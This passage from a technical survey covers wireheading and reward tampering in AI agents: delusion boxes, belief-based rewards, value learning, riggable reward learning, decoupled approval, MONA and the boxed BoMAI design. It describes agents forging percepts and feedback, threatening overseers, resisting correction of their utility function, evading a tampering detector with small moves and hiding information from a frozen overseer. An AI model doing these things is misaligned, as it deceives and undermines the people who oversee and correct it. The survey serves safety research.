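|---|---|---|
| The camera image | 0.875 | 1 |
| The coin | 0.875 | 0.5 |

If the bet is judged by the camera image, the agent makes the image agree with its bet and always wins. When the coin itself decides the bet, the agent's model predicts that using the box to alter the image would make it miss the next toss and have to guess from then on, so it leaves the box alone, apart from any experiments during training. A translating agent has a simpler reason not to forge its images, because a forged image of a translated page leaves the real page untranslated, and a model that represents both will predict this.

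Hibbard's agent needs to keep watching only because the coin is unpredictable. He notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without looking. Such an agent gains nothing by either using or avoiding the box.

The argument also requires the model to represent the coin and the image as different things. The agent can learn the difference by switching the box on for a step or two and then off. The image returns to what it was before, so something other than the image must have stored what it showed. An agent that never tried this might have a simpler model with one variable for both. The designer's description of the coin would then match the image, and using the box would again yield 1.

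The experiment resembles Cohen and colleagues' test with the piece of paper. Their agent uses the test to find out what its goal is, whereas Hibbard's agent already has its goal and learns only that its camera can be wrong.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have much simpler and more serious problems than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. But that mistake does not benefit the person who makes it, even by his own standards. By contrast, an agent that mistakes images of pages for pages gets a high score for forging pages, and it will not discover the error from its percepts as long as it keeps forging them.

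Hibbard admits that he has two examples and no proof for a broad class of agents. Mennen's version keeps AIXI's whole mixture and replaces the sum of rewards with a utility $u(q,a_{1:m})$ that depends on the program the world runs on and on the agent's actions:

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q:\,U(q,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}u(q,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The agent now uses percepts only to eliminate programs, so forging them does not in itself increase its utility. Mennen writes that the utility function only has to compute everything that happens in a given program and decide how desirable it is. This would be hard, because the function would have to recognize a translated page in any program, however that program represents paper and ink.

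### Rewarding beliefs

In the 2021 article, Everitt and colleagues turn Hibbard's idea into a general remedy for input tampering. An agent that plans with a model usually keeps a summary of what its history implies about the present, called a belief state. It might be a list of probabilities or the internal state of a neural network. The designer can give this belief state $B_t$ to the reward function in place of the latest observation:

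$$R_t=R(O_t;\Theta)\qquad\longrightarrow\qquad R_t=R(B_t;\Theta).$$

On the grid, an agent that has just taped a picture to its lens knows it did so. Its view contains one more diamond, but its beliefs about the goal area stay the same, and so does its reward.

The reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly, and this can become harder as the agent learns. Suppose the model represents 90% confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1). After further training, it might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that uses the first number would then encourage the opposite of what the user wants. An agent that foresees such changes may try to preserve its present model, even when further training would make its beliefs more accurate. An agent that ignores them has no instrumental goal to influence the model, provided that the reward function stays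 fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. The same choice between foreseeing and ignoring changes arises, with much the same drawbacks, for an agent that scores the future with its present reward function.

Even with a stable model, the agent can exploit any belief state to which the reward function assigns the wrong value. The beliefs must also contain the relevant facts. For a model trained to predict observations, tracking the real diamonds is useful only if they might come into view again. On the grid they might, because trying to add a fifth picture removes all the pictures and clears the lens. If the pictures were permanent and covered the whole view, the model could predict every later observation without representing any real diamonds. A designer can reduce this problem by giving reward only when the task is clearly complete, which gives the agent an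 incentive to make its results visible.

Everitt and colleagues combine belief-based rewards with scoring by the current reward function, and conclude that under reasonable assumptions the resulting agent has no instrumental goal to tamper with its reward. They derive this from diagrams and leave building such agents and checking that they behave as predicted to later work. They also leave open how to specify a good reward function.

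### What the designer has to write

A person giving rewards can judge pages without defining what makes a page good, but a model-based agent needs that definition. Somebody has to write it before the agent has the model that the definition will apply to.

Defining utility over the world is easy for chess, because the designer knows the whole environment. For the physical world, Hibbard suggests giving the agent descriptions that an algorithm later matches to parts of the learned model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The description of John Smith could include his name, address, appearance and recordings of him. Hibbard leaves the matching to research on recognizing people and objects. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. A match may also change as the model develops. A wrong match is more dangerous than none, because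 the agent will then pursue the wrong goal.

Even if every description has the right match, the utility function may still be wrong. Everitt and Hutter say it probably will be, because designers do not fully know their own preferences, and bugs and limited programming time keep them from expressing all the ones they do know. They cite an agent that learned to play Road Runner, a video game in which the player runs from a pursuer. Although nothing had deceived the agent about the state of the game, it let itself be killed at the end of the first level to avoid playing the harder second one.

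A function that refers to people's happiness can bring back the incentive to manipulate them. An agent that drugged a person to make her happier would not be deluded, since its model would correctly represent her as happier.

If the utility function is wrong, the designer may wish there were still a person giving rewards. Suppose the function counts pages of fluent French, and the agent fills pages with fluent French unrelated to the originals. A reward-giver would press 0 as soon as she saw the result. Here the agent learns from her complaint only that she is displeased, which doesn't change the number of fluent pages. The agent has no reason to threaten her for a better score, but if she tries to rewrite the function and the agent foresees the consequences, it has a reason to stop her. Hibbard's proof that an agent will not choose to change its own utility function is reassuring when the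 function is right, but it applies equally to the function that counts fluent pages.

### AIXI with other utility functions

*Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that, under certain assumptions, an unbounded utility function makes the expected utility of every policy undefined, so AIXI has nothing to maximize. De Blanc calls one of these assumptions possibly not so plausible. The expected utility is undefined because each extra bit only halves a program's weight, while a slightly longer program may describe a world with vastly more of whatever the function counts. A function that counts translated pages therefore needs an upper limit.

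In a December 2025 article, Wyeth and Hutter work out which utility functions AIXI can use. They say their framework covers the earlier proposals by Mennen, Hibbard and Orseau. A utility function over histories can still reward forged percepts, so their generalization does not by itself protect against the delusion box.

The main difficulty is that some of AIXI's hypotheses predict only a finite history. A program may output ten percepts and then run forever without producing another. No algorithm can identify all such programs in advance, so the mixture has to include them. Ordinary AIXI adds up the rewards received before the output stops, but a general utility function needs a rule for valuing an unfinished history.

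Martin and colleagues proposed treating the missing probability of a next percept as the chance of death, which requires the designer to assign a utility to every finite history. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the real chance of death. They consider it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance, where the hypothesis has stopped making predictions and anything might come next. They then value each policy by its worst case across all ways of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations. They do this with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging for probabilities that need not add up to 1.

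They illustrate the death reading with an agent that has two actions. Action 1 brings a reward of 1 and is safe. Action 2 brings a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With discount factors $\gamma_t=2^{-t}$, always choosing action 2 is worth

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}2\cdot 2^{-t}\cdot 2^{-t}=\frac23,$$

while always choosing action 1 is worth $\sum_t 2^{-t}=1$. The agent plays safe.

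Wyeth and Hutter remark that the ignorance reading gives action 2 a higher value than this, because 0 is not among the possible rewards. If the predictions stop after $t$ percepts, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 at every later step, so the whole history is worth at least $2-2^{-t}$. This happens with probability $2^{-(t+1)}$, and the value of always choosing action 2 becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}2^{-(t+1)}\,(2-2^{-t})=\frac43.$$

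The agent now prefers the risky action, although the rewards and probabilities have not changed. If 0 were a possible reward, the worst continuation would give no reward and both interpretations would give 2/3. A designer who hopes that the prospect of being switched off will restrain an agent therefore needs to know how the agent interprets a hypothesis that stops predicting.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning that two histories that agree for long enough have almost the same utility. Without continuity, an optimal policy may not exist. In their example, the agent can collect a single reward at any step $t$, and the reward is $1-1/t$. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, so no policy is optimal. An agent that always waits gets nothing, as Mennen had pointed out with nearly the same example.

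Under the ignorance reading, a machine that can approximate the utility function and the probabilities from below can also approximate the value of the best policy from below, though there may be no way to tell how close the approximation is. This can fail under the death reading, for instance when rewards may be negative. This computability advantage doesn't directly improve the known methods for approximating AIXI, which need only a weaker property. Wyeth and Hutter also don't claim that ignorance justifies assuming the worst.

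The article shows mathematically how to give AIXI a utility function, but it doesn't provide a safe one. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the article, Wyeth writes that he doesn't imagine it is easy to write down a utility function that is both safe and useful, and that the article does not tackle this problem directly.

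## Learning what the person wants

A designer who gives an agent a utility function has to write it in advance, and the agent may resist if she later tries to correct a mistake. She could instead build an agent that doesn't know the right utility function and has to infer it from what people say and do. A person's rewards would then count only as evidence of what that person wants, so a reward the agent forged should be worthless as evidence. Whether the agent treats it that way depends on how it interprets evidence it produced itself.

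### A probability for every utility function

The value learner that Dewey proposed in 2011 has a probability distribution over utility functions. With $m$ as the last step, it chooses

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{h_m}P(h_m\mid h_{t-1}a_t)\sum_{u}P(u\mid h_m)\,u(h_m).$$

The first factor is the probability of a complete history $h_m$ if the agent takes action $a_t$ and then continues with its best plan. $P(u\mid h_m)$ is the probability that $u$ is the right utility function, given that history. The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains that the agent evaluates each future using the distribution over utility functions that would hold if that future came about.

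Suppose a translating agent is 80% sure that its user wants accuracy and gives a 20% chance that she cares only about fluency. An accurate translation is worth 0.6 by either standard. A fluent invention is worth 0 if she wants accuracy and 1 if she wants fluency. If the agent asks her first and then does what she prefers, it can expect

$$0.8\cdot 0.6+0.2\cdot 1=0.68.$$

It could also forge a note in her handwriting that says she cares only about fluency. If $P(u\mid h_m)$ is defined so that notes are always true, then in that future it is certain that she cares only about fluency, and the plan is worth 1. Dewey's formula doesn't prevent this, because it leaves the choice of $P(u\mid h_m)$ to the designer.

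### When the reward is the evidence

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to ordinary rewards. Their agent takes one action $a$, which leads to a state $s$, and then receives one reward $r$. It has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts events, so $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability of the state and $B(r\mid s)$ that of the reward. $C$ is about values. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the person's true utility function, and $C(u\mid s,r)$ is that probability once the reward has arrived. To value an action, the agent averages over states, rewards and utility functions in turn:

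$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

Under $C$, the reward is the exact utility of the state, so a reward of $r$ rules out every utility function with $u(s)\neq r$. The remaining functions all assign the state the value $r$, so their average is also $r$. The formula therefore reduces to the expected reward, and this value learner behaves exactly like a reward maximizer.

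In one of Everitt and Hutter's examples, a chess program considers two possible utility functions, both of which give a neutral position 0. The first, which is correct and has a probability of 2/3, gives a loss −1, while the second gives a loss +1. The program can lose on purpose and rig its reward sensor to show 1. Only the second function fits a reward of 1 for a loss, so the program concludes that its user wanted it to lose and values the plan at 1, compared with 0 for the neutral position.

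Everitt and Hutter's remedy is to restrict the agent's choice of actions. It may take an action only if, in every state that could result and for every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s),$$

where $C(r\mid s)$ is the total probability of the utility functions that give $s$ the value $r$. Losing with a rigged sensor fails this test, because the program is certain of a reward of 1 but gives only a 1/3 probability to a loss being worth 1. Losing with an honest sensor passes, but it is worth $-\tfrac23+\tfrac13=-\tfrac13$, so the program prefers the neutral position.

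The condition ensures that the agent cannot expect an action to shift its beliefs about the true utility function in any particular direction:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u).$$

This is a version of conservation of expected ethics, a principle from *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015). Everitt and Hutter compare it to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. The agent can still learn from the reward it actually gets. But the value of a permitted action reduces to $\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which doesn't contain the reward.

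The designer doesn't have to list the forbidden tricks, and the condition can rule out threats too. Suppose the robot that takes vinyl records hostage is 99% sure that its owner assigns hostage-taking a utility of 0, and thinks there is a 1% chance that she assigns it a utility of 1. If the robot is certain that she would send a reward of 1 under threat, it predicts that reward with probability 1, but the probability based on its beliefs about her utility is only 0.01. Because the two probabilities differ, the robot may not take the records.

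In a small simulation, Everitt and Hutter let two agents choose among 20 states, which combined five situations with four conditions of the reward sensor. The reward maximizer always chose a state in which the sensor was stuck at the maximum. Under most settings, only states with a working sensor passed the test for the restricted agent.

The method's main drawback is that $B$ and $C$ have to agree in every honest state. A designer can derive $C$ from the agent's predictions in a few states that she knows to be honest, and two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation. Everitt and Hutter leave open how to do this reliably in general. If the agent becomes too good at predicting feedback, there may also be no action that passes the test. Suppose the translating agent has overheard its user say that she wants accuracy, but it still assigns that only an 80% probability. Asking her would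 be certain to raise the probability to 100%, so the test forbids the question even though it is honest.

The proof covers an agent that takes a single action. It also doesn't rule out accidents, because a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test in a state that every utility function values at 0.

### Reading what people do

An agent can infer a person's utility function from her behavior instead of relying on rewards. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. In the cooperative version, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the person and the agent both try to maximize her utility function, but only she knows what it is.

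A person's action gives evidence about the situations it leads to as well as the one she is in, so false evidence in one situation is easier to catch. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that an agent that is unsure what she wants also has a reason to keep her feedback reliable. They add that methods relying on this uncertainty need accurate estimates of it, which are hard to get from neural networks.

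Inverse reinforcement learning requires an assumption about how behavior reflects values, usually that people act more or less optimally. An accurate model of the person can help when the agent uses threats. Suppose a robot threatens its owner's records to make her press its reward button. If it models her well, it would understand that she presses the button to save the records and would infer that she loves them. If it assumes that she presses the button when she is pleased, it would infer that she enjoys the threat. Everitt and Hutter warned in 2016 that, at least in its most straightforward form, inverse reinforcement learning gives the agent a reason to falsify its evidence so that it points to a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and colleagues also constructed a case in 2017 in which the cooperative version fails to prevent corrupted data.

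### An agent that writes its own feedback

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter imagine a city called AItopia, where an AI manages water, electricity, traffic and public funding and learns what residents want from a web form. While testing a better form, the AI discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It soon approves all its own actions, including those approvals, and the residents' preferences count for less and less.

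The AI in this story has a separate component, a reward predictor, that turns feedback into a reward function. Everitt and Hutter calculate what false feedback is worth with a very simple predictor that works like a database. Asked about a history, it returns the latest reward on file for that history. Suppose every history has a true reward below 1/2. With honest data, the agent can get at most

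$$\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\cdot\tfrac12=\frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)}.$$

If the agent adds a false entry to its data at every step, assigning the current history a reward of 1, it gets a total discounted reward of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ this is 100, while honest data would give it at most 50. The agent learns a reward function from feedback, but it can then get more reward by falsifying the data it learns from.

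Everitt and Hutter call this a direct incentive, because the agent gains from the false data's effect on the predictor. To isolate it, they compare two plans that produce the same actions and observations but different data, and the agent has a direct incentive if it prefers one plan to the other. An indirect incentive is any other reason to prefer a plan that happens to falsify data.

A better predictor might give low rewards for the first attempts at falsification. Everitt and Hutter expect that a long enough campaign of falsification would still mislead many practical predictors, and its later rewards could outweigh the early losses. Slower learning would increase those losses, but it would also make the predictor slower to learn from the person's own corrections.

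The designer can remove the direct incentive by having the agent score its plans using only feedback already received. The agent then has the drawbacks of any agent that ignores future changes to its objective, and it acts on outdated feedback. For example, an agent may know that people object to stealing, but if its reward predictor hasn't learned this yet, the agent steals until somebody notices and corrects it. An agent that took future feedback into account would expect the correction and might never steal.

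### A single reasoner

False feedback works on the AItopia system because one component knows that the feedback is false and another believes it. Everitt and Hutter also consider an agent in which the same probability distribution predicts the feedback and interprets it. For any plan $\pi$ and possible data $d$, the rules of probability then require

$$\sum_d P(d\mid\pi)\,P(u\mid d,\pi)=P(u).$$

Although the agent can expect to learn something, it can't expect its beliefs to move in a direction it has chosen. If it already knows exactly what the data will be, it learns nothing from them.

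In the translation example, this agent remembers writing the forged note, so its belief that the user wants accuracy stays at 80%. A fluent invention is then worth only 0.2, an accurate translation 0.6, and asking her 0.68, so the agent asks. Everitt and Hutter prove that such an agent has no direct incentive to falsify data, by comparing plans that lead to the same actions and observations. They call the setup somewhat contrived, because honest data are usually more informative and so help the agent choose better actions. This gives the agent a further reason to leave the data alone, as in the case of the forged note.

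The drawback is mainly practical. Engineers like to build systems from separate components, and exact Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation. The agent also needs sound beliefs about how feedback relates to values. Suppose it is certain that its owner presses 1 only when she is satisfied. If it predicts that she will press 1 after a threat, it must also predict that the threat will satisfy her. It would then threaten her with no intention of tampering. The impossibility theorems for corrupted rewards imply that rewards alone may never correct this mistake, since the same rewards can come from a satisfied owner or a frightened one.

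### Errors that reinforce themselves

An agent with no direct incentive to manipulate its feedback can still get stuck repeating an action that corrupts it. In an example from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, an agent scores its plans with the feedback it has so far. One of its actions has the side effect of adding an entry to the data file that assigns the maximum reward to taking that action again. The agent doesn't plan to falsify anything, but if it takes the action once by accident, the new entry gives it a reason to repeat the action, and each repetition adds another such entry.

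Feedback about situations the agent isn't in can help deter manipulation. If people have told the agent many times that a manipulative action and what follows it are both worth 0, it may never try the action, or may try it only once. Everitt and Hutter point out that one can always imagine a more damaging action that overwrites these warnings too. They don't say how much of this feedback would be enough in practice.

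### A child who chooses which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already acting on it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer settles the question. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is banking and 1 if it is medicine.

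They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent only discovers facts about the world that determine the right reward function. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities $P(R\mid\mu)$ for each reward function $R$ in each possible environment $\mu$, such that for every complete history $h_n$

$$P(R\mid h_n)=\sum_\mu P(R\mid\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h_n).$$

The process is unriggable if the agent cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with. In that case, the average

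$$\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi)\sum_R P(R\mid h_n)\,R$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$, and this remains true at every later point. Otherwise the process is riggable. The child's question can be any of these, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| What the child believes | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Learning process |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but the child doesn't know on what | None | Uninfluenceable |
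| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Decides the answer | Riggable |

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove a partial converse, that for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best behavior, though it may have a larger set of environments. This uninfluenceable process can be strange. When the parents answer independently and both would say banker, it gives the child the reward function $\tfrac32R_B-\tfrac12R_D$, where $R_B$ rewards banking and $R_D$ rewards medicine.

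Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent's reward function favors the side it plays. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. The chance of a reward function that favors white is 1/2 either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent reverses the rule, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. A test that compared only average beliefs would not detect this.

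A riggable process can even lead an agent to choose an action that is worse by every reward function it might learn. Suppose the mother will say banker, the father will say doctor, and asking the mother loses 1 point whichever career is right. By the banker's reward function, asking the mother yields 9 and asking the father yields 10. By the doctor's, asking the mother yields 0 and asking the father yields 1. Asking the father is better by both, but the child asks the mother, because it then learns the banker's function and gets 9 by it, whereas asking the father would teach it the doctor's function, by which it would get 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an optimal agent never does this if its learning process is unriggable, and that every riggable process leads to it under some relabeling of the reward functions.

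### What she would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also describe how to make any learning process uninfluenceable by basing it on what would have happened if nobody had turned the agent on. An agent that must maximize the reward function somebody put in an envelope an hour ago can't change that function. If it must maximize whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own. If it must maximize what somebody *would have* written by then had nobody turned it on, it can still put its own note in the envelope, but the note doesn't reveal what the person would have written.

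In general, the designer picks a default policy $\pi_0$, and the agent learns what reward function would have resulted from following it:

$$P(R\mid\mu)=\sum_{h_n}P(h_n\mid\pi_0,\mu)\,P(R\mid h_n).$$

If the default policy is to do nothing, a robot gains nothing by threatening or drugging its owner, because it has to satisfy the owner as they would have been without its interference.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a grid where the agent can walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. The money is worth 10 by the banker's reward function and the stethoscope 1 by the doctor's, and each step costs 0.1. An agent that asks nobody gives each function half the weight. The default policy goes straight to the mother, so her answer counts as the correct one. They trained the agents 1,000 times in each setting, and the best policies had the following values:

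| What the parents would say | Ordinary agent, by its own standard | Ordinary agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent answers, equal odds | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first setting, the ordinary agent already knows what the mother will say but asks her anyway, because only her actual answer makes banking certain. In the second, it knows that both parents would say "doctor", so it avoids them and takes the money while that still counts for half. In the third, it asks the father because he is closer, although he disagrees with the mother half the time.

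The designer has to specify the default policy and what counts as an answer, which in this case includes defining "asking" and "parent" for the agent. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants an uninfluenceable process must work out much of it in advance.

In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter prove that the same method removes the direct incentive to falsify data. The agent has to simulate the feedback it would have received under the default policy, which takes extra computation. It also can't steer the simulated feedback toward a question it needs answered. They suggest a default policy that seeks knowledge, which makes useful feedback more likely. Another difficulty is that a complaint about something the agent did would never have arisen if it had done nothing, so the complaint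 matters only as a clue to what the person would have said about other things.

### Questions about actions the agent did not take

Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents also relies on a hypothetical judgment. Such an agent takes the action that a person would approve of most if she thought about it for a long time. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind turned this into a training method, which they called decoupled approval.

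At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a person about the other. Her answer takes into account the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only has to seek high approval at the present step. Training uses her answer to reinforce the action she was asked about, not the one carried out, so an action that corrupts her answer gets no credit for doing so.

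Suppose a robot's owner rates translating at 0.6 and threatening her at 0, but adds 1 to every answer while she is under threat. If the robot always asks about what it has just done, she rates threats at 1 and translating at 0.6, so it learns to threaten her. If it instead threatens her half the time and chooses what to ask about independently of what it has just done, her answers average 1.1 for translating and 0.5 for threats. Fear raises both averages by 0.5, so translating still scores 0.6 higher and the robot learns to translate.

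Uesato and colleagues prove this for any corruption that adds the same amount to every answer in a given state. With $k$ as the action in question, $\delta(s,k)$ as the honest approval, $c$ as the corruption and $\pi_\theta$ as the policy with parameters $\theta$, the average update is

$$\mathbb E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big].$$

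The term with $c$ disappears because $c$ doesn't depend on $k$ and the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$ is zero.

Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. A robot could, for instance, demand praise for its threats. Suppose this adds 2 to her answers about threats only. If the robot threatens her with probability $p$, her average answer about threats is $2p$, so threatening beats translating once $p$ is above 0.3. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough at each step, as it would in this example with $p$ below 0.3.

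They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represents the value of the feedback, so the agent can change the feedback by pushing or throwing the blocks. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback that reached the agent was ever off by more than 10 points.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
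| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is presumably accidental. The better of the two decoupled agents tampered no more often. Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from using approval, and decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half.

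The detector caught all the tampering by a separate agent that hadn't trained against it. But the agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff in 46% of episodes.

These were favorable conditions for decoupled approval. The approval came from a neural network trained on the true rewards, not from a person, and most agents trained for about 100 million steps. A real supervisor would also have to judge actions whose results she never sees.

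### Later work on approval

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related way to produce approval without a person. They had a language model rewrite a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. They rated each rewritten application by having a frozen model make the loan decision and scoring that decision.

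The agent learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its summary, and the frozen model's decisions came to depend on it. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it could still exploit the frozen model. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on the plan's results. They acknowledge that an agent trained this way still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, for instance by making her believe an action will turn out well.

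*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) repeats a MONA experiment in which an agent can block a camera to collect its reward twice. With a learned model as the overseer, the agent in the best run never cheated this way, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, far less often than under the same method with an ideal overseer.

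## Limiting how far the agent plans or departs from human conduct

An agent that seeks approval only for its next action gains nothing from a scheme whose benefits come later. When a person still gives ordinary rewards, a designer can try to get similar protection by making the agent myopic, so that it counts only the rewards of a short period, or by keeping its behavior close to that of someone the designer trusts.

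Myopia alone is a weak safeguard, because a myopic agent can still gain reward from a threat that works immediately, and a very capable agent might accomplish a lot in an afternoon. One proposal therefore combines myopia with confinement behind a locked door.

### A room with one door

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, describe BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a relative of AIXI that runs on a computer in a sealed room. The reward-giver, whom they call the operator, sits in the room with it. Work proceeds in episodes of $m$ steps. In each step the agent displays some text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. In episode $i$ the agent maximizes the expected value of

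$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)},$$

which contains no reward from any later episode.

The operator can leave at any time by pressing a button. Before the door opens, the computer ends the episode and assigns a reward of 0 to each remaining step. The next episode starts when an operator returns and the door locks again. Cohen and colleagues include the operator because a person can judge an argument or a research plan, which nobody knows how to score with a program, and not as a safety measure.

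Suppose the agent thinks of a message that would lead the operator, once she acted on it outside, to give the agent control of its own reward. The message is useless to it, for the following reasons:

1. The agent chooses its actions only for the rewards of the present episode.
2. Its message can affect the outside world only when information leaves the room, and none can leave while the door is shut.
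3. By the time the door opens, the episode is over and the computer has recorded all its rewards.
4. The takeover therefore adds nothing to the total that the agent is maximizing.

If honest work earns 0.6 per step in a 100-step episode, the agent gets 60 by working to the end. It gets only 24 if it sends the operator out after step 40 to carry out the plan, however well the plan goes. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent unambitious. The rule does give the agent a reason to keep the operator in the room until the last step, since it loses reward for each step she misses, but the episode's time limit keeps this from going on forever.

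All this requires a room that information cannot leave. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues sketched a design in which the operator sits in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum in each gap and a metal cage to block radio signals. She types by blocking laser beams. If air leaks into either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation, killing the operator. Cohen and colleagues consider her job much safer than a coal miner's, and the room affordable for a large company. They also ask whether she could signal to the outside by blocking neutrinos, of which a person stops about one every few years.

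### Learning from a mentor

A learning agent normally has to try things out, which is dangerous where some mistakes are irreversible. BoMAI leaves this to a second person, the mentor, who chooses all the actions in some episodes while the agent learns from the results. The probability of such an episode is

$$p_i=\min\{1,\;\eta\cdot \mathrm{IG}_i\},$$

where $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is the amount of information the agent expects to gain from it, about the world and about the mentor's way of acting, and $\eta$ is a constant.

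Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of $p_i^2$ over all episodes is finite. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn. Each episode yields on average at least $p_i\cdot\mathrm{IG}_i$ of information, which is at least $p_i^2/\eta$, so the squares cannot add up to infinity. The agent may never stop calling on the mentor completely. If $p_i$ fell as $i^{-0.6}$, the sum would still be finite, but the agent would call her in about 630 times in the first million episodes.

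A further theorem compares the agent's reward with hers. With $V^{B}_i$ and $V^{h}_i$ as the expected reward in episode $i$ when the agent or the mentor acts, it states that with probability 1

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\,\big(V^{B}_i-V^{h}_i\big)\ge 0.$$

The agent's predictions become accurate for both its own plans and the mentor's, and it picks the plan it predicts will do best. In the long run, it therefore cannot do noticeably worse than she does. Cohen and colleagues expect it to do far better, because no person learns everything her observations could teach her. They think that if the operator supplied enough data about cancer, for example, the agent could propose groundbreaking research even with a mentor who was not good at the subject. This is speculation, since the theorem guarantees only the mentor's level of performance. The theorem also requires the agent's hypotheses to include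 a correct simulation of the whole world, so nobody can run such an agent.

### A reward that sits in memory

The agent earns nothing from power outside the room, but it acts on a learned model that could be wrong about this. Rewards are stored in a computer's memory, which somebody can alter later. One hypothesis is that the reward for a step is whatever the operator sent, and another is that it is whatever the memory cell ends up holding. Both fit the record equally well as long as nobody has touched the memory, as with the number on the box and the number the camera records. An agent acting on the second hypothesis has a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside the room that eventually changes the memory cell.

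BoMAI plans each episode with the single model that is most probable at the start of it. Less probable models don't affect its plans, whereas the agent with the piece of paper ran its test on a hypothesis that it thought 99.8% likely to be false. So it is enough if a harmless model is the most probable.

The prior is designed to bring this about. Each model is a program with two working tapes. During an episode the program can use only a short tape of $\ell$ cells. Between episodes it can use an unlimited tape but cannot output rewards. A program that treats the outside world as frozen during the episode can compute outside events afterward, on the unlimited tape. A program whose reward depends on the outside effects of the agent's messages must compute those effects before it outputs the reward, so it needs more of the short tape. The prior multiplies a program's weight by $\beta < 1$ for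 each cell of the short tape. At $\beta=0.01$, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of $10^{20}$, and experience cannot make up the difference if both programs predict the same percepts.

In 2019 the penalty counted only the cells of the short tape. The 2021 version also counts the program's internal states, because a program with twice as many states can store as much as one with an extra cell.

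### The assumption about memory

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards in it do not depend on anything outside the room that the episode's actions have influenced. Their safety theorem is

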